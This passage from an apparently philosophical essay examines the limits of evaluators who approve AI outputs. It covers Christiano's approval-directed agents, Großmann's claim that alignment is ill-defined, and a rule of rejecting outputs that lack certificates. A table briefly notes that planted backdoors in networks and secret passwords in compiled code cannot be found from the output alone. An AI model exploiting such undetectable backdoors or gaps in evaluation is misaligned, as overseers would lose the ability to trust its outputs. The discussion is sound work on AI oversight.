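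The diagonal argument doesn't apply to this evaluator because D is an ordinary program and can't run an evaluator that uses the oracle. But if the programs being judged can use the same oracle, we can write a new version of D that calculates the evaluator's verdict and does the opposite. The evaluator then needs a stronger oracle, and the same problem recurs if the programs can use that one too. So no evaluator can be right about every program that has access to the evaluator's own verdict.

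The halting oracle also isn't enough to judge whether an ordinary program halts on every input. Putnam points out that a procedure given unlimited time can decide in the limit exactly the questions that a machine with a halting oracle can answer. Unlike the machine with the oracle, the procedure may never signal that its answer is final.

A plan can also depend on the verdict even when no computer is involved. For example, the plan might be for the city to drain the reservoir if the council approves the plan, and to leave the reservoir alone otherwise. The council can deal with this by asking what would happen if it approved the plan. This question has a definite answer, which the council can find without predicting its own decision.

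Even if a fully informed verdict exists, it can be a bad guide for someone with less information. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh rates the action that is actually best as 1 and every other action as 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across.

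Hugh could instead give 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0.999 for taking the detour and 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. The detour now has the higher expected rating. A plain yes or no, even from someone who knows everything, is a poor basis for decisions under uncertainty because it doesn't show how bad a mistake would be.

### Four kinds of difficulty

Evaluators may be unable to establish a property for four different reasons:

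- It would take too much work to find the fact.
- No general method can find the fact in every case.
- The fact isn't in the output, because it concerns how somebody made it.
- There is no fact until somebody fixes a standard.

The table applies these to the main cases. "Too costly" describes the worst cases, since tools can settle many easier ones. A particular program may also have a proof even if no method works for all programs.

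| Claim | Difficulty | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A program never deletes files, whatever its input | No general method | A proof for this program, or one bad input |
| A program halts on every input | No general method, even in the limit | A proof for this program |
| A network with inputs of fixed length has no bad input | Too costly | A verification tool, or one bad input |
| A network with random Fourier features has no planted backdoor | Too costly | The key, if there is one |
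| Nobody holds a key to a network whose first layer compresses its inputs | Not in the output | Evidence of where the random numbers came from, or the key |
| A login program with clean source code has no secret password | Not in the source code | A test of the compiler that translated it |
| A text matches no book in the library | Too costly | A full search, or the title of a matching book |
| The writer of a text didn't copy it | Not in the output | A record of what the writer read |
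| A picture contains no encrypted message | Too costly | The recipient's private key |
| A mathematical manuscript has no errors | Too costly | A formal proof of the right statement, or one error |
| In a complete model, no sequence of valve operations cuts off the hospital | Too costly | An interactive proof, or one short sequence that does |
| The water plan has no harmful side effects | No fact until somebody fixes a standard | A definition of harm and a time horizon, then evidence |
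| An AI system is aligned | No fact until somebody fixes a standard | A target fixed in advance, then evidence |

Some claims that sound alike are hard to check for different reasons. A checker can find out whether a text matches a book by comparing it with the books in the library. But a match doesn't prove that the writer copied the book, because a writer can repeat a book by accident, so the checker would also need to know how the text was written.

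The reason an output is hard to check determines which kinds of approval can track the property. If the fact only takes too much work to find, an evaluator with unlimited time will find it and know when the search is over. If no general method exists for finding it, an evaluator with unlimited time will still reach the right verdict on a refutable claim, but may never know that the verdict is final.

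Studying an output for longer doesn't reveal a fact that the output doesn't contain. With statistically undetectable backdoors, for example, a verdict based only on the model's weights can be well defined, but it can't show who holds a key to the backdoor.

If nobody has set a standard, even complete knowledge of a plan's effects doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. For example, an exact forecast of the lead in the city's water wouldn't be enough without a standard for how much lead is acceptable.

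Unlimited time doesn't necessarily produce a standard either. In Putnam's examples, the fact stays the same while the procedure searches for it. But Hugh's values may change as he thinks. His verdict might keep changing forever, so that he has none in the limit, or it might depend on which argument he heard first, so that he has several possible ones. Christiano avoids the endless changes by restricting Hugh to a few hours, but somebody still has to specify what Hugh reads and in what order.

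### Großmann's claim that alignment is not well defined

Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, whichever of two approaches people take. If they judge a system by the harm it turns out to cause, they run into the problems of hindsight and time horizon that his Transformer example illustrates. An aligned system may also cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. If they instead measure alignment against a target, somebody has to specify the target, and he sees three problems with this:

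- People disagree about what the target should be. It could be a user's instructions, intentions or interests, or the values of society as a whole, and these can conflict.
- Even if people agree to aim at what users want, how users behave is incomplete evidence of what they want.
- The target changes over time, and AI systems may help to change it. Großmann calls this *performative target shift*. For example, people who use AI systems every day may come to accept decisions by AI systems that they would once have rejected.

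Narrow targets also involve contested choices. Großmann cites researchers who removed gender bias from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. They removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Somebody had to decide that the first was a harmful stereotype and the second was part of the meaning of "queen".

The best reply is that a property can depend on a standard and still be well defined once somebody states the standard. A contract's legality depends on the country and the date, but lawyers don't conclude that legality is undefined. "This system is aligned" likewise needs a stated standard, whereas "this system takes only the actions on this list" already includes one. Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, so the dispute is about broad ones.

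For broad targets, he considers a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to align AI systems with principles that come from a fair process rather than with one fixed set of values. He finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set, but objects that it only replaces the problem of choosing values with the problem of defining a fair process.

Moving the problem from values to procedure is still progress, because people who disagree about values often accept the same courts and elections, and outsiders can usually check whether officials followed an agreed procedure. Before it looks at any plan, the city could hold a public consultation and then publish a list of harms, a limit for each one and a horizon of thirty years. Each plan would then either meet this standard or fail it, even if the engineers couldn't determine which.

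Großmann also discusses Dai and Xiao's argument that developers can manage conflicting objectives together without resolving the conflict. He agrees that this can produce useful systems, but replies that somebody has to keep making choices about values. His reply is a good objection to the idea that developers can solve alignment once and for all, but it doesn't show that any particular choice is undefined.

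Performative target shift is harder to deal with. The city can keep its verdict definite by using the standard it published before it saw the plan, but the people who live with the plan in twenty years may not share that standard. Approval-directed agents have a similar problem. Christiano wants Hugh to become wiser and Arthur to follow Hugh's improved judgement, but if Arthur influences Hugh's values, it also influences what counts as good behaviour.

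Großmann is right that "aligned" isn't well defined without a standard or a date, but approval can be well defined if we specify the evaluator, the standard and the time.

### Rejecting whatever lacks a certificate

An evaluator who returns "no verdict" leaves someone else to decide whether to use the output. A simple rule is to reject every output that comes without a certificate the evaluator can check. "Approved" then means that the maker supplied a certificate and it passed. If the checker has a time limit, every output gets a definite verdict by a known time. If the specification is right and the checker has no flaws, the evaluator never approves a bad output. Christiano's policy of sending back programs he can't follow is an informal version of this rule.

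Melo and colleagues apply a similar rule to whole AI systems when they recommend building only provably aligned ones. They describe these systems as a countable set, but the set of all programs is also countable, so we can't infer from countability how many useful systems the rule would exclude.

The number of good outputs lost depends partly on how good makers are at producing certificates. If a journal had accepted only the main results in OpenAI's October manuscripts that came with Lean proofs, it would have rejected about 58 per cent of the main results, although many of those may be correct. This loss will shrink as AI systems get better at writing proofs, but other losses will remain. If NP and coNP differ, some networks with no bad input have no short proof of that fact, so even a perfect maker couldn't get them approved. There is also no known certificate that an essay is original,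 so a teacher who followed the rule would have to fail every student, including those who wrote original essays.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works well, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse such designs, he says, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things" the system could do.

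Whether the rule is worth following depends on how much harm a bad output would do. In the earlier example of an AI reviewer that finds nine flaws in ten, 40 sound programs get a clean report for every flawed one that does. Using a program that has a clean report but no proof is therefore worthwhile on average if a flawed program does less than 40 times as much harm as a sound one does good. That is probably true of software that sorts invoices, if the user keeps backups, but not of software that controls a nuclear reactor.

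The rule also assumes that rejection is safe. A user who rejects an invoice program can keep sorting invoices by hand, but a city that rejects the water plan has to keep using its old reservoir, which nobody has proved harmless either. If the city applied the rule to every option, it would have to reject them all, so it has to accept at least one without a certificate and compare the others with it on evidence that falls short of proof.
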